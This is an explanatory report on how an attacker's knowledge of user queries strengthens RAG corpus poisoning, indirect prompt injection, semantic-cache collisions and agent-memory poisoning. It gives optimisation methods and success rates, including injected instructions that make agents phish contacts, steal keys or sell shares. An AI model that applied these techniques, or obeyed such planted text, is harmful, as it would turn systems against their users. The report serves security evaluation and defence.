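# How observing real user traffic strengthens attacks on deployed AI systems

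## What an attacker can learn about the questions users ask

A traffic-informed attack on an AI system is tailored to the requests that users send, or that the attacker believes they send. Security researchers often test systems with a static benchmark instead, which is a fixed set of attacks and tasks that they write before seeing the system and do not adapt to it. A real attacker can sometimes find out what users ask and choose targets accordingly. How much this helps depends on the type of attack and on whether the attacker knows only what users tend to ask or can read what a particular user is asking now.

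### Deployed systems and their traffic

A large language model (LLM) is a program that produces text in response to text. People usually use one as part of a larger system. *LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025) defines an LLM-based system as the model together with the software around it, which may include a user interface, databases, connections to other programs, and modules that process inputs and outputs. A help desk that answers students' questions can be such a system. So is an AI agent, in which the model also operates tools, for instance to read a calendar or send an email. A system is deployed once real users rely on it, and their requests, or queries, are its traffic.

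The query distribution is the share of all user requests that each kind of request makes up. The large providers publish coarse versions of theirs. OpenAI reports in *From asking to doing* (2026) that practical guidance, writing and information-seeking are the leading uses of ChatGPT, and that requests involving images and other media make up 7.8% of messages worldwide and more than a tenth in Brazil and Colombia. Anthropic found in the March 2026 edition of its Economic Index that the ten most common tasks accounted for 19% of Claude.ai conversations in February, down from 24% the previous November.

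These mixes change over time. In the June edition, Anthropic (2026) put personal use at around 35% of conversations on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends. Requests for recipes were 2.3 times as frequent at 6 p.m. as on average, and on 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, tax questions were eight times as common as on an average day in May. Users also change what they ask because of the answers they get, and Li (2026) models this feedback loop in *When Both Sides Adapt*. Li cites comparisons in which public chat logs from 2023 and 2024 differed enough from deployment data to make predictions worse, and an attacker who works from old logs has the same problem.

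### How planted text reaches a model

Many deployed systems use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system fetches documents relevant to a query and gives them to the model with the query. *MIRAGE* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual steps. Ahead of time, the system turns every document in its collection into an embedding, a list of numbers representing the text, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. When a query arrives, the system embeds it too and measures how close it is to each document, commonly by the angle between their embeddings. The model then writes its answer from the few closest documents, the operator's standing instructions and the query. If the system takes the top five documents, the sixth-closest has no effect on the answer.

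Anyone who can add to the collection can try corpus poisoning, which means planting documents so that chosen queries retrieve them. A planted document may contain a falsehood or a prompt injection, which is a set of instructions hidden in material that a model reads and meant to make it act against its user's wishes. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2025) calls an injection direct when the user types it in and indirect when it sits in outside data that the model retrieves, such as an email. Indirect injection exploits an old weakness in computer security. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), explains that agents generally combine trusted instructions and other data into a single input, with no firm line between them.

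*A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) adds that one poisoned document can affect every user whose query retrieves it, possibly long after the attacker planted it. The attacker therefore writes the document before users ask their questions and does not control what they ask.

### Four grades of knowledge

An attacker can have four levels of knowledge about the coming queries. An attacker who knows nothing about them can only write a general attack that may not fit them. Guessing the topics is better and often easy, because a system's purpose suggests them and pages such as OpenAI's *Signals individual data*, updated in October 2026, show which subjects come up most in ChatGPT messages. A sample of real queries also shows their wording and lets the attacker count how often they occur instead of guessing. The attacker can set some of these queries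 aside to test whether an attack works on requests that weren't used to build it. At the highest level, the attacker reads each request in one user's session as it is sent. An API router can do this because it passes requests from a user's software to a model provider and can read both sides in plain text.

An attacker can guess more of what users ask when the traffic is concentrated on fewer questions. *Agentic Search in the Wild* (2026) covers more than 14 million requests to a search service and finds little repetition. The ten most frequent queries made up 0.59% of all requests and the top hundred 1.51%, while 38% of distinct queries occurred exactly once, so an attacker could not predict many of them word for word. *What Students Actually Ask* (2026) describes a much narrower system, a student support service with 4,093 queries on record. About a fifth asked about the status of something,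 and 21.3% drew on 114 stored answers, one of which served 49 queries. The two studies' figures are not directly comparable, because the search study counts repeated queries and the student study links questions to stored answers. Still, a student who had used the support service a few times could probably have guessed a fair part of its traffic.

The labels researchers give their attacks can hide how much the attacker knows about users' queries. *ToxicRAG* (2026) presents a corpus-poisoning attack as black-box, meaning that the attacker builds the documents without access to the victim's model or retriever, but the attacker has the exact target questions in advance. The paper notes that black-box is not the same as "knowledge-free". In *GASLITEing the Retrieval*, Ben-Tov and Sharif (2024) assume an attacker who can inspect the retriever's inner workings, and they vary the attacker's knowledge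 of the queries over three levels. An attacker can therefore know the system without knowing what its users ask, or the reverse. Chen and colleagues call their own attack "query-agnostic", but although their attacker sees no user queries, it picks a source document and invents questions people would be likely to ask about it, which counts as guessing the topics on the scale used here.

Defenders have paid less attention than attackers to unknown queries. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts 135 works by whether the target is fixed and known beforehand or is an aggregate, such as all future queries about a subject. The target is an aggregate in 31 of the 64 attack papers, 2 of the 56 defence papers and 1 of the 15 evaluations. Some of those 31 attack papers try to extract the contents of a private collection without planting any text, so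 fewer than 31 involve planted text.

A live view differs in kind from even the best of the other grades because it lets the attacker read a query before choosing an attack. Someone who knows the query distribution perfectly still has to choose before knowing who will ask what. *PIDP-Attack* (2026) considers an attacker in the path of the request, for example through a compromised plugin or a proxy server, and therefore assumes no prior knowledge of the query. Such an attacker would lose little by knowing nothing about the query distribution.

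Knowledge of one person's habits falls in between. Shi and colleagues give the example of a user who regularly asks Gemini, Google's model, to summarise unread email. An attacker who knows this sends an email that will be in the inbox when the user next asks. The attacker is still predicting the request, and although the prediction is very good, it fails on a day when the user asks for something else.

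### Two meanings of "adaptive"

Security papers often report that "adaptive" attacks beat static ones by a wide margin. "Adaptive" usually means tuned to a particular model or defence, whatever the users ask, which this report calls defence-adaptive. Those margins therefore mostly don't measure the value of knowing the traffic. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), for example, defines both kinds of attacker without mentioning the query distribution: a static attacker writes the injection beforehand without querying the target, while an adaptive attacker watches how the deployed agent behaves and revises the injection.

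The experiments tend to mix adaptation to the model with adaptation to the user's request. When Shi and colleagues tried injections tuned to Gemini 2.0 on Gemini 2.5, the attack success rate (the share of attempts that achieve their aim) fell from 92% to 18%. Injections tuned afresh to the newer model reached as much as 94.6% in one scenario, but this figure comes from a different test, so the gap between 18% and 94.6% is only a rough guide to what retuning adds. Within each scenario of the tuning experiments, the user's request was also identical in every training and test prompt. The attacks were therefore tuned to both the model and the exact request, and the results don't show how well they would have worked on other requests.

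CAISI's experiment comes closer to separating the benefit of seeing users' tasks from the benefit of learning the model's weaknesses. Its red team developed new attacks on an agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using a random subset of the user tasks in a simulated office, and tested them on held-out tasks from the same office. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest existing attack. The new attacks also worked in three other simulated settings (travel, banking and the messaging service Slack) whose tasks the team had not used to develop them, which suggests that most of the gain came from learning the model's weaknesses. The experiment didn't measure how much the sample of tasks contributed, because it included no attack tuned to the tasks alone.

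The figures from He and colleagues are also hard to compare. Averaged over defences on one small model, the success rate of the best attack rose from 21.7% for static attacks to 41.8% for adaptive ones. But the static figure covers 420 cases, while the adaptive one covers only 40, because running all of them would have cost too much. Those 40 were selected because they were vulnerable. Part of the difference may therefore come from the change of tasks, and none of it comes from knowledge of users. *PIArena* (2026), a platform for testing prompt injection, separately recommends that developers test a defence across varied user tasks and that they test it against attackers who refine their attempts in response to it.

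### Success over traffic

A short formula keeps the two apart. Let p(q) be the share of query q in the traffic and s(q) the attack's rate of success on that query. Then success over the traffic as a whole is

S = Σ p(q) s(q),

where the sum runs over all queries. Versions of this are already in the literature. Shi and colleagues write the attacker's ideal as expected success over the unknown distribution of user prompts and private data, and Ben-Tov and Sharif use a probability over the targeted queries. A static benchmark with n equally weighted tasks sets every p(q) to 1/n. Its score predicts success in deployment only if that happens to be a fair stand-in for the real mix, a condition that Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calls distributional validity. In these terms, defence-adaptive tuning raises s(q) itself, while knowledge of the traffic lets an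 attacker put the high values of s(q) where p(q) is large.

An attack that succeeds 60% of the time on one topic and never elsewhere scores 0.01 × 60%, or 0.6%, on a benchmark of 100 equally weighted topics, so a tester would reasonably ignore it. If that topic makes up 40% of real traffic, the same attack scores 0.4 × 60%, or 24%. A broad attack that succeeds 10% of the time on every topic scores 10% in both settings, so it does much better than the narrow attack on the benchmark but worse in deployment. The two attacks score equally when the narrow attack's topic makes up one sixth of traffic.

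The difference between an attack's two scores is exactly the sum over q of (p(q) − 1/n)(s(q) − s̄), where s̄ is the attack's average success on the benchmark. If s(q) is the same for every query, each term is zero, so knowing the traffic helps an attacker only when success varies with the query. S can also change with the traffic, even if the attack and the model stay the same. For example, an attack that worked only on tax questions would have had an S eight times as high on 14 April as on an average day in May.

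The same example shows how much each level of knowledge about the traffic helps the attacker. Suppose the attacker can prepare a narrow attack for any one of the 100 topics, with 60% success on that topic and none elsewhere. Picking a topic blindly yields 0.6% on average, whatever the traffic looks like, so an attacker with no knowledge does better with the broad attack, which yields 10%. An attacker who knows the distribution picks the big topic, which accounts for 40% of queries, and gets 24%. When one topic is this common, a small sample is usually enough to reveal it, since the chance that ten random queries include none about it is 0.6 to the tenth power, or about 0.6%. An attacker with a live view can match the attack to each query after reading it, and gets 60%. In general, knowing the distribution lets the attacker choose the single attack with the highest average success across all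 queries, while a live view lets the attacker choose the best attack for each query, which never gives a lower average.

The illustration assumes that the attacker gets one try. An attacker who could plant a hundred documents, one per topic, might approach 60% with no knowledge of the traffic, provided the documents did not interfere with each other.

Whether s(q) varies depends on how the planted text reaches the model. With RAG, s(q) is the chance that the query retrieves the text multiplied by the chance that the model then follows the text's instructions. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (Chang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) tested retrieval on 11 standard document collections and found that malicious text not fitted to any query was never retrieved for natural queries. If the text is never retrieved, S is zero however persuasive the injection is. Retrieval alone is not enough either. *SearchInject*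 (Zhou, Jing and Qian, 2026) reports no confirmed hijack in 104 follow-up cases of its own, even with its defence switched off.

Chang and colleagues point out that many earlier tests guaranteed that the malicious text would be retrieved, for instance by putting it in the latest email and having the user ask about the latest email. These tests fairly model an agent that opens whatever arrived last, and someone attacking such an agent may gain little from knowing what else people ask. But when a system searches a large collection, whether the attack happens depends on the query.

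## Planted documents and cached answers aimed at expected questions

If a system passes the k best-matching documents to the model, a planted document must be closer to the query than the k-th best genuine one to be included. Chang and colleagues measured this threshold, with k set to 5, on the 11 collections mentioned above. On a collection of biomedical texts, the fifth-best genuine document had an average similarity to the query of about 0.64, where 1 is the maximum, and every attack got its document into the top five. On MS MARCO, a collection of 8.8 million web passages with real search queries, the average was 0.75 for queries where the attack worked and 0.82 where it failed. A handful of genuine documents that answer a query well protects it, while the size of the collection made no visible difference.

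### Why attackers aim at the average query

An attacker who knows the exact query can write text whose embedding nearly matches the query's. With only a sample of likely queries, the attacker needs one text that is close to many of them. *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages* (Zhong, Huang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the approach that later work builds on. The attacker maximises the text's average similarity to the sampled queries, then tests it on held-out queries.

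Retrievers (the programs that embed and rank documents) commonly measure similarity by the dot product of two embeddings, which equals the cosine of the angle between them when both have length one. The average of many dot products is the dot product with the average, so a single point can stand in for the whole sample. GASLITE, the attack that Ben-Tov and Sharif developed, uses this form. Given sample queries q₁ to qₙ and a retriever that turns a text x into the embedding E(x), the attacker looks for the text p that maximises

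[(1/n) Σ E(qᵢ)] · E(p).

The part in square brackets is the centroid, the average embedding of the sample.

The attacker wants a high probability that a new query from the same traffic retrieves the planted text. That probability depends on how well the genuine documents match each query, and the attacker in this setting cannot read the collection. Average similarity to the queries is an imperfect substitute, because a text can score well on average and still fall just short of the score needed for retrieval on most queries.

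The geometry also limits how similar one text can be to many queries at once. If all embeddings have length one, a text's average similarity to the sampled queries can be at most the length of their centroid. The square of that length is the average similarity between pairs of queries in the sample, counting each query's similarity to itself. If questions about mortgages have an average pairwise similarity of 0.81, one text can reach an average similarity of 0.9 to them. For a broad mix of questions with an average pairwise similarity of 0.25, the limit is 0.5, and genuine documents will usually be closer to the queries. An attacker facing broad traffic therefore does better to sort the sample into clusters and plant one text for each, as Zhong and colleagues do, and Ben-Tov and Sharif as well.

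In the 2023 experiments, a single planted passage reached the top 20 results for 84.2% of held-out queries from Natural Questions, a set of general-knowledge questions. That result was for Contriever, a retriever trained without labelled pairs of questions and answers. On retrievers trained with such pairs, one passage reached the top 20 for 1% or less of the same queries, but 500 passages reached it for at least half of the queries on every retriever tested this way. Ben-Tov and Sharif later found Contriever unusually easy to attack, so the many results in this field that rest on it alone probably overstate the danger for other systems.

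### GASLITE at three levels of knowledge

Ben-Tov and Sharif tested nine retrievers on MS MARCO. Each planted passage opened with a message the attacker wanted readers to see, followed by text fitted to the queries. An attack succeeded if at least one planted passage appeared in the top ten results.

At the first level, called "Knows All", the attacker knows one exact query and plants one passage for it. Across 50 randomly chosen queries, the planted passage ranked first every time on all nine retrievers.

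At the second level, "Knows What", the attacker targets everything people ask about one concept. The eight concepts, which included Harry Potter, vaccines, mortgages and Boston, each had between 116 and 494 real queries. The attacker saw half of each concept's queries and was tested on the other half. Ten planted passages among 8.8 million achieved an average top-ten visibility above 50% on six of the nine retrievers.

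The third level, "Knows (Almost) Nothing", covers general search traffic. The attacker planted 100 passages, and the test used about 7,000 held-out queries on all subjects. Results for four of the nine retrievers fall between 5 and 20%, two are far above that range and three are below it, so Ben-Tov and Sharif's summary of 5 to 20% for most models is a little generous.

| Retriever | One known query, 1 passage | One concept, 1 passage | One concept, 10 passages | Broad traffic, 100 passages |
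|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 100% | 99.9% | 100% | 93.6% |
| Contriever-MS | 100% | 99.2% | 99.9% | 53.9% |
| Arctic | 100% | 51.4% | 79.0% | 18.6% |
| E5 | 100% | 42.6% | 70.4% | 9.5% |
| ANCE | 100% | 29.2% | 61.0% | 12.9% |
| mMPNet | 100% | 24.7% | 55.6% | 5.7% |
| GTR-T5 | 100% | 17.0% | 45.0% | 3.4% |
| MiniLM | 100% | 12.4% | 37.9% | 0.9% |
| aMPNet | 100% | 5.0% | 26.5% | 0.5% |

### Does the fall measure the value of information?

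On E5, success falls from 100% to 70% to under 10% as the attacker knows less, but the levels also differ in how wide a range of queries the attack has to cover and how many passages the attacker plants. Comparing the levels in each row therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the attacker's knowledge. The name of the third level is also misleading, because an attacker who knows "almost nothing" receives 25,000 real queries from the same source as the test queries. That is far more data about traffic than the concept attacker gets, though this attacker has no narrow target.

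A controlled test would fix the target and the number of passages and vary only what the attacker has seen. For mortgage questions, it would compare an attacker who has seen no queries, one who knows only the topic, one who has seen a sample of the queries, and one who has the full list. GASLITE's evaluation doesn't include this experiment, but several of its side results bear on how much seeing queries helps an attacker.

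The number of passages is the easiest factor to hold constant. With one passage in both cases, success on E5 falls from 100% for a single known query to 42.6% for a concept. Some of that drop must occur because one passage now has to work for dozens or hundreds of different questions.

For broad traffic, Ben-Tov and Sharif also simulated a perfect attack, whose passages land exactly on the centroids of the query clusters. With the same queries and the same number of passages (100) as GASLITE, it reaches 47.1% coverage on E5, compared with GASLITE's 9.5%, and 81.1% on Arctic, compared with 18.6%. The difficulty of writing text with the desired embedding therefore accounts for about two fifths of the gap between GASLITE and full coverage on E5, and about three quarters on Arctic. Better information about users would not close that part of the gap. On MiniLM, even the perfect attack reaches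 only 1.3%, which suggests that 100 passages are too few to cover such varied queries in its embedding space.

The attack's success also depends on the traffic. When the researchers repeated the broad attack with 100 passages on Natural Questions instead of MS MARCO, success rose from 9.5% to 45.4% on E5 and from 12.9% to 41.3% on ANCE, though the attacker had learned nothing more about the users. The researchers attribute the difference to MS MARCO's more challenging mix of queries. The collection also shrank from 8.8 million passages to 2.7 million, but Chang and colleagues' results suggest that size alone matters little.

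Ben-Tov and Sharif came closer to isolating the effect of the attacker's information by looking at the 30% of held-out queries least similar to anything in the attacker's sample. For the iPhone concept, the attack succeeded on 57% of these queries, compared with 64% of all held-out queries. For mortgages, the rates were 59% and 72%. Having seen a similar question therefore helps the attacker, but most of the attack's success remains without one.

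In the second, they replaced the attacker's real sample with about 250 synthetic queries per concept, written by a language model that had seen three example queries. The target and the number of passages stayed the same. The synthetic sample occasionally did as well as the real one, but the results depended heavily on the quality of the invented queries. For these concepts, an attacker who knows the topic and has a few example queries seems to get much of the benefit of a real sample, though not reliably.

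Passages can also work on traffic they were not fitted to. Passages that the researchers fitted to general MS MARCO queries did notably better on specialised questions about finance and science than on held-out MS MARCO queries. Zhong and colleagues had seen similar transfer on Contriever, where 50 passages fitted to Natural Questions reached the top 20 for 94.1% of questions about finance. A narrow target can evidently more than make up for a poorly matched sample of queries.

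Ben-Tov and Sharif then took the ten Harry Potter passages they had fitted to web searches, planted them unchanged in the text of the seven novels, and loaded the novels into a popular chat application. They asked it 20 invented questions about how the books portray Harry. A planted passage reached the model for 65% of the questions, and the answer became negative about Harry for 35%. Copies of the hostile message with no fitted text reached the model for 5% of the questions and changed no answers. The sample is small, but the searches that shaped the passages ("who played cedric in harry potter") had little in common with the test questions ("Is Harry Potter egotistic?") beyond the topic.

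### Knowing the question and knowing the retriever

GASLITE fits its passages to both the queries and one particular retriever. A simpler comparison method fills the passage with the sample queries, which requires no knowledge of the retriever. When the attacker had one exact query, this method put the passage in the top ten between 31% and 96% of the time, depending on the retriever. The attacker's message on its own never reached the top ten. Against a whole concept, the same method averaged about 1%.

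The value of a list of queries therefore depends on what else the attacker has. Knowing the exact question is useful by itself. A sample of questions on a topic helped this crude method very little, but it greatly helped an attacker who could also tune the text to the retriever. That tuning doesn't transfer well. GASLITE's passages rarely worked on retrievers outside the family they were tuned for, and Zhong and colleagues' passages hardly ever did.

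*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack aimed at exact questions. The attacker picks a question and a false answer, then plants five texts. Each text must be retrieved by the question and lead the model to the false answer. Zou and colleagues tested 100 questions on each of three collections, with Google's PaLM 2 answering and Contriever as the default retriever. In the version that needs no access to the retriever, each text includes the question itself. This version's success rate was 97% on Natural Questions, 99% on HotpotQA (questions that draw on more than one Wikipedia article) and 91% on MS MARCO.

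Without the question in them, the same supporting texts succeeded 69%, 100% and 57% of the time, so including the exact wording added 28 points on the first collection, nothing on the second and 34 points on the third. These gains understate the value of knowing the question, because the attacker wrote even the shortened texts with the question in view. An attacker who knew the question did no better with full access to this retriever's parameters, succeeding 97%, 94% and 90% of the time.

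The second condition matters as much as the first. Zou and colleagues also planted passages of near-random text made by the 2023 method. The system almost always retrieved these passages for the target questions, but the model gave the attacker's answer at most 3% of the time.

### From retrieval to harm

Chang and colleagues tested the known-question attack by planting one text for each targeted query. Each text combined a short opening fitted to the query with a malicious instruction. They needed only ordinary paid access to the embedding model, which cost about $0.21 per targeted query for OpenAI's. On seven of the 11 collections, an opening of five to ten tokens (words or pieces of words) put the text among the top five results almost every time. MS MARCO and a collection of debate arguments were harder, but longer openings typically raised the rate above 80%. On a finance collection,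 the planted text reached the top five for every query with seven embedding models and for 90% of queries with the eighth, OpenAI's.

They then attacked an email assistant, using a mailbox from the public archive of emails from Enron, the failed energy company. A language model read one employee's messages and wrote ten questions that this person might often ask. The researchers planted one malicious email for each question, and it ranked in the top five results for that question in nearly every trial.

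Results after retrieval varied widely. With GPT-4o running a single agent, an instruction to send a phishing link to all of the user's contacts succeeded in 92 to 98% of trials, while an instruction to run a program that steals login keys succeeded in 2 to 4%. When several agents shared the work, the key theft succeeded in 72 to 80% of trials. The researchers suggest that the agent running the program treated the other agents as trustworthy and never received the suspicious email. Knowing the question brought one factor in s(q), the chance of retrieval, close to one, but did much less to raise the other, the chance that the model obeys.

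In each of these trials, the user asked a question the attacker had prepared for. The 80% is therefore a value of s(q), and success over all traffic depends on how often the ten questions come up. If they made up a fifth of the employee's requests, ten planted emails would succeed on about 16% of requests, assuming the emails had no effect on other questions. If they made up 1%, the figure would be 0.8%. Chang and colleagues don't estimate this share. The ten questions also came from the victim's own mailbox, which gave their attacker an advantage that an outsider would lack.

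The two services compared earlier show how much the share of requests an attacker can reach may vary. On the large search service, an attacker who planted a perfect text for each of the hundred most frequent queries would reach about 1.5% of requests, plus any near variants that also matched the texts. At the student support service, the questions matched to a single stored answer made up 1.2% of requests, nearly as much.

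Planted text can still be retrieved when a user's wording differs slightly from what the attacker expected. When Chang and colleagues rephrased the users' queries, retrieval of the planted text fell by less than ten points on most collections. An attacker who can guess roughly what users will ask therefore often doesn't need their exact words.

### Poisoned caches

Some systems save money by reusing answers from a semantic cache, which stores each answer with the embedding of the question that produced it. When the similarity between a new question's embedding and a stored one exceeds a threshold set by the operator, the system returns the stored answer without running the model. Amazon and Microsoft both offer such designs, and one cache may serve many customers. A cache's response times can reveal what other people have asked.

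Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Similarity to Vulnerability*, showed how an attacker can plant an answer in such a cache without being able to edit it. The attacker sends a malicious request whose embedding collides with that of an innocent question. The system stores its answer to the request, then returns that answer to the next person who asks the innocent question.

The researchers chose 50 questions from Natural Questions as targets. Their stronger method produced a collision for about 86% of them on two kinds of cache, and 81% to 83% of the target questions returned the injected behaviour. Hit rates were 80.6% on Amazon's service and 88.3% on Microsoft's. In a test with agents whose cache stored tool choices and results, the attack cut accuracy from 87.0% to 3.2%. The researchers also describe a financial assistant that sold 5,000 shares from a user's account after the user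 asked for advice based on recent news.

Collisions are easier to engineer in a semantic cache than in a conventional hash function, the usual way to index stored data. The hash function scatters similar inputs, but a semantic cache has to group similar questions together to save money. Zhang and colleagues show that if a stored answer is right for 20% of incoming questions but the cache returns it for 25%, at least a fifth of those returns must be wrong. Operators who loosen the matching threshold to save more money therefore accept more wrong matches even when nobody is attacking.

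As with the planted emails, the 86% figure applies only if somebody asks the target question. The experiment sent each question straight after planting its entry, but cached entries in a live system expire, so a user has to ask before then. If a question makes up a share p of traffic and the system receives n independent requests before the entry expires, the chance that at least one of them is the target question is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With 1,000 requests, that chance is 63% for a question that makes up 0.1% of traffic and 1% for one that makes up 0.001%.

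Very popular questions may also be hard to target because somebody has probably asked them already, and a cache that returns the closest stored match would then return the genuine entry rather than the planted one. If so, the best time to attack is just after the genuine entry expires, or when a subject is new and about to become popular. The attacker would need to know when people ask as well as what they ask. The study doesn't test this.

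### Defences and what they cost

Operators of document collections can filter out suspicious passages. GASLITE's passages read like nonsense, and a filter for unnatural language caught them without removing any genuine passage. A second filter looks for embeddings of unusual length, which the attack tends to produce on some retrievers. Attackers who adapted to the first filter kept most of their success, while the success of those who adapted to the second fell from nearly 100% to 9.6%.

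Keyword search resisted attack better than embedding search in Zhong and colleagues' tests. None of their passages affected BM25, a standard method that matches words instead of embeddings. However, BM25 often misses relevant documents that use different words from the query. Combining the two kinds of search might keep most of the benefit of both, but Chang and colleagues did not test their attack on such systems, or on ones that re-rank the results with a second model. Keyword search also may not stop an attacker who knows the question, since a text that contains the question shares all of its words.

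A simpler defense is to choose a retriever that is harder to attack. When an attacker planted ten passages aimed at a concept, a planted passage reached the top ten results 26.5% of the time with aMPNet and 70.4% with E5. The two retrievers are similarly accurate on ordinary searches, with aMPNet scoring 39.7 and E5 41.8 on a standard 100-point scale. E5 places even unrelated texts close together, and Ben-Tov and Sharif suggest that this makes it more vulnerable by letting one passage lie near many queries at once. But the choice of retriever helps only if the attacker has to guess the question. Both retrievers ranked the planted passage first every time when the attacker had the exact question.

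Giving each user a separate cache fully prevents cache attacks, because the attacker's entries are never matched against anyone else's questions. It also loses much of the saving from caching, since users can't reuse answers to each other's questions and the system stores many near-identical answers. Zhang and colleagues also tested a lighter measure, adding a secret string to every question before embedding it, which lowered the hit rate by at most 21 percentage points.

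*LaCache*, a design by Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026), checks the answer as well as the question. When a new question matches a stored one, the system generates the first 20 tokens of a fresh answer and compares them with the start of the stored answer. If the two differ too much, it discards the match and answers from scratch. The reasoning is that an attacker can shape the malicious request freely but has much less control over the answer, which must differ from the genuine one to do any harm.

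The defense reduced the share of malicious entries that reached the victim from 79–95% to 0–4% for two main attacks, including the collision attack just described. These figures count only entries for which the model had produced the attacker's intended answer. A third attack, which supplies false background material with the question, still got through 14% of the time. Filters for unnatural language did far worse on all three attacks. A language model acting as judge caught nearly every collision attack but missed 87% of the background-material attacks.

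LaCache makes the cache modestly less efficient. With its check in place, the cache reused answers for 85 to 93% of harmless rephrased questions, compared with 95 to 100% without it. Generating the extra tokens took 108.5 milliseconds per query, or 68.6 when a smaller model did it. Liang and colleagues estimate that the system keeps 73 to 97% of the computing that an unprotected cache would save. LaCache protects equally well whether or not the attacker has predicted the question correctly, so it doesn't rely on keeping the traffic secret.

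The guarantee covers only answers that clearly differ from the genuine one, so it does not cover subtle misinformation. The researchers report that one kind of adapted attack succeeded 17% of the time, though in most of those cases the user also received the genuine answer.

A different approach inspects the wording of the stored question. In *Similarity Is Not Validity*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026) observe that poisoned entries tend to combine a rewrite of the target question with leftover material that doesn't belong to it. Their defence looks for this pattern in the raw text because an embedding can lose it. It blocked between 82.0% and 98.2% of poisoned entries across three kinds of attack, but wrongly flagged 5% of legitimate ones.

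## Attacks built from a few sample queries or invented ones

Many of the highest success rates above come from attacks in which the attacker knew the victim's exact question in advance, and several researchers object that real attackers rarely do. *Sweeping Promptable Spoofs under the DirtyRAG* argues that such attacks require unrealistic access, because the attacker must watch conversations as they happen, write a document to suit each query and plant it before the system answers. An operator could prevent this by freezing the document collection or letting slow requests time out. The paper proposes an attack in which the attacker sees no queries, and a benchmark, RAGAttack Bench, for testing attacks under more realistic conditions.

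The objection applies well to an attacker who waits for the question, but less well to one who predicts it, because a document planted a month before a freeze is already in the collection. The risk therefore depends heavily on how well an attacker can predict questions and how much real traffic they need to do so.

Chen and colleagues make a similar complaint, listing 12 earlier attacks (counting variants separately) and what each one requires. Six need the exact query, and five need queries on the right topic. The remaining one needs neither, but its attacker must see inside the retriever and know other documents in the collection. Their own attack, MIRAGE, replaces real queries with ones a language model invents.

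### Questions invented from a document

MIRAGE starts from a genuine document that the attacker wants to contradict, such as a medical abstract or a financial report. A language model lists the document's factual claims, then writes questions about them as six kinds of reader: a novice, a learner, an explorer, a critic, an expert and an analyst. These roles come from a 1987 model of how people search for information. The language model writes three questions per role for each claim, 18 in total, and Chen and colleagues found little benefit in more. A language model then fits a false version of the document to these questions, using stand-ins for the victim's retriever and model. The attacker plants only this one version.

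The researchers ran 1,000 trials on each of three public collections, covering biomedical research, company finances and recent events in the United States. In one set of tests the attacker tried to falsify a single fact, and in the other a single planted document had to mislead people asking about any fact in the original document. The published success rates cover only trials in which the planted document reached the top five results, so the last column below multiplies each rate by the share of trials in which that happened, to give success over all test questions.

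| Collection | Attacker's aim | Document in top five | Model misled once it was there | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedical | One fact | 75.7% | 78.3% | 59% |
| Finance | One fact | 99.7% | 95.8% | 96% |
| Events | One fact | 100% | 74.8% | 75% |
| Biomedical | Whole document | 40.2% | 46.8% | 19% |
| Finance | Whole document | 40.5% | 42.7% | 17% |
| Events | Whole document | 89.7% | 17.5% | 16% |

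Guessed questions can support a strong attack on one fact. In those tests, though, the model that invented the questions received the source document and the correct answer, and was told to write questions with that answer. It already knew the subject of the question and had to guess only the wording. When the attacker didn't know which fact people would ask about, success fell to between 16% and 19%. Some of that drop may come from the scoring, because the whole-document tests had no fixed false answer to look for.

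Chen and colleagues also compare MIRAGE with six older attacks. Several of these normally rely on knowing the query, but the researchers gave all six the same invented questions, so the comparison shows how such attacks perform when the attacker has to guess. PoisonedRAG, built from the invented questions and aimed at one fact, succeeded on about 39% of biomedical questions, 83% of finance questions and 54% of questions about events. MIRAGE did better on all three, mostly because its documents were more persuasive once retrieved. No attacker in the study had the real questions, so it remains unknown how much guessing lowers the success rate.

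Inventing the questions more carefully seems to help the attacker only moderately. On the biomedical collection, replacing generic invented questions with questions based on the six roles raised the share of planted documents in the top five from 74.2% to 80.3%. The rate at which those documents misled the model hardly changed, from 60.8% to 61.4%. Multiplying the two rates implies that overall success rose from about 45% to 49% of all questions. Tuning the document to be persuasive then reduced retrieval somewhat but raised overall success to 59% (or 53%, since two of the paper's tables disagree about the final success rate).

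Two defences that try to disturb the match between question and document achieved little. Rewording the user's question before the search lowered the planted document's retrieval rate by 1.4 points and its success rate once retrieved by about three. Fetching 20 documents instead of five gave the model more genuine evidence, and the planted document, once retrieved, misled it less often (62.8% of the time). But the planted document was also retrieved more often (95.1% of the time), so the attack's overall success rate was 60%, almost the same as with five.

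### Likely requests to an agent with a memory

Some agents keep a long-term memory, a store of notes from earlier sessions, and look up the notes closest to the current task before they act. *MemMorph* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) attacks this store. The attacker can't see what the agent looks up, so they have a language model write 200 requests that fit a short description of a scenario, such as monitoring a website's health. The attacker then groups the requests into three clusters and plants three notes that make a risky tool look like the sensible choice, fitting each note to the centre of the nearest cluster.

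In the tests, the agent had access to both a safe tool and a risky one, such as one that diagnoses a faulty process and one that shuts the server down. The tests covered ten language models and nine scenarios from three benchmarks, with 200 tasks in each. At least one planted note reached the agent in more than 90% of tasks on every benchmark. On average across the models, the agent picked the risky tool in 78%, 59% and 75% of tasks on the three benchmarks, 15 to 26 percentage points above the best rival attack on each.

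That margin is weak evidence about the quality of the invented requests. The paper doesn't specify what the rival attacks knew about the queries. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues removed parts of their attack one at a time, but only parts that affected how the notes were written. Planting three notes in the same style, for example, cut success on one model from 78.6% to 59.4%. They didn't test the attack with real requests in place of the 200 invented ones, or with only a handful.

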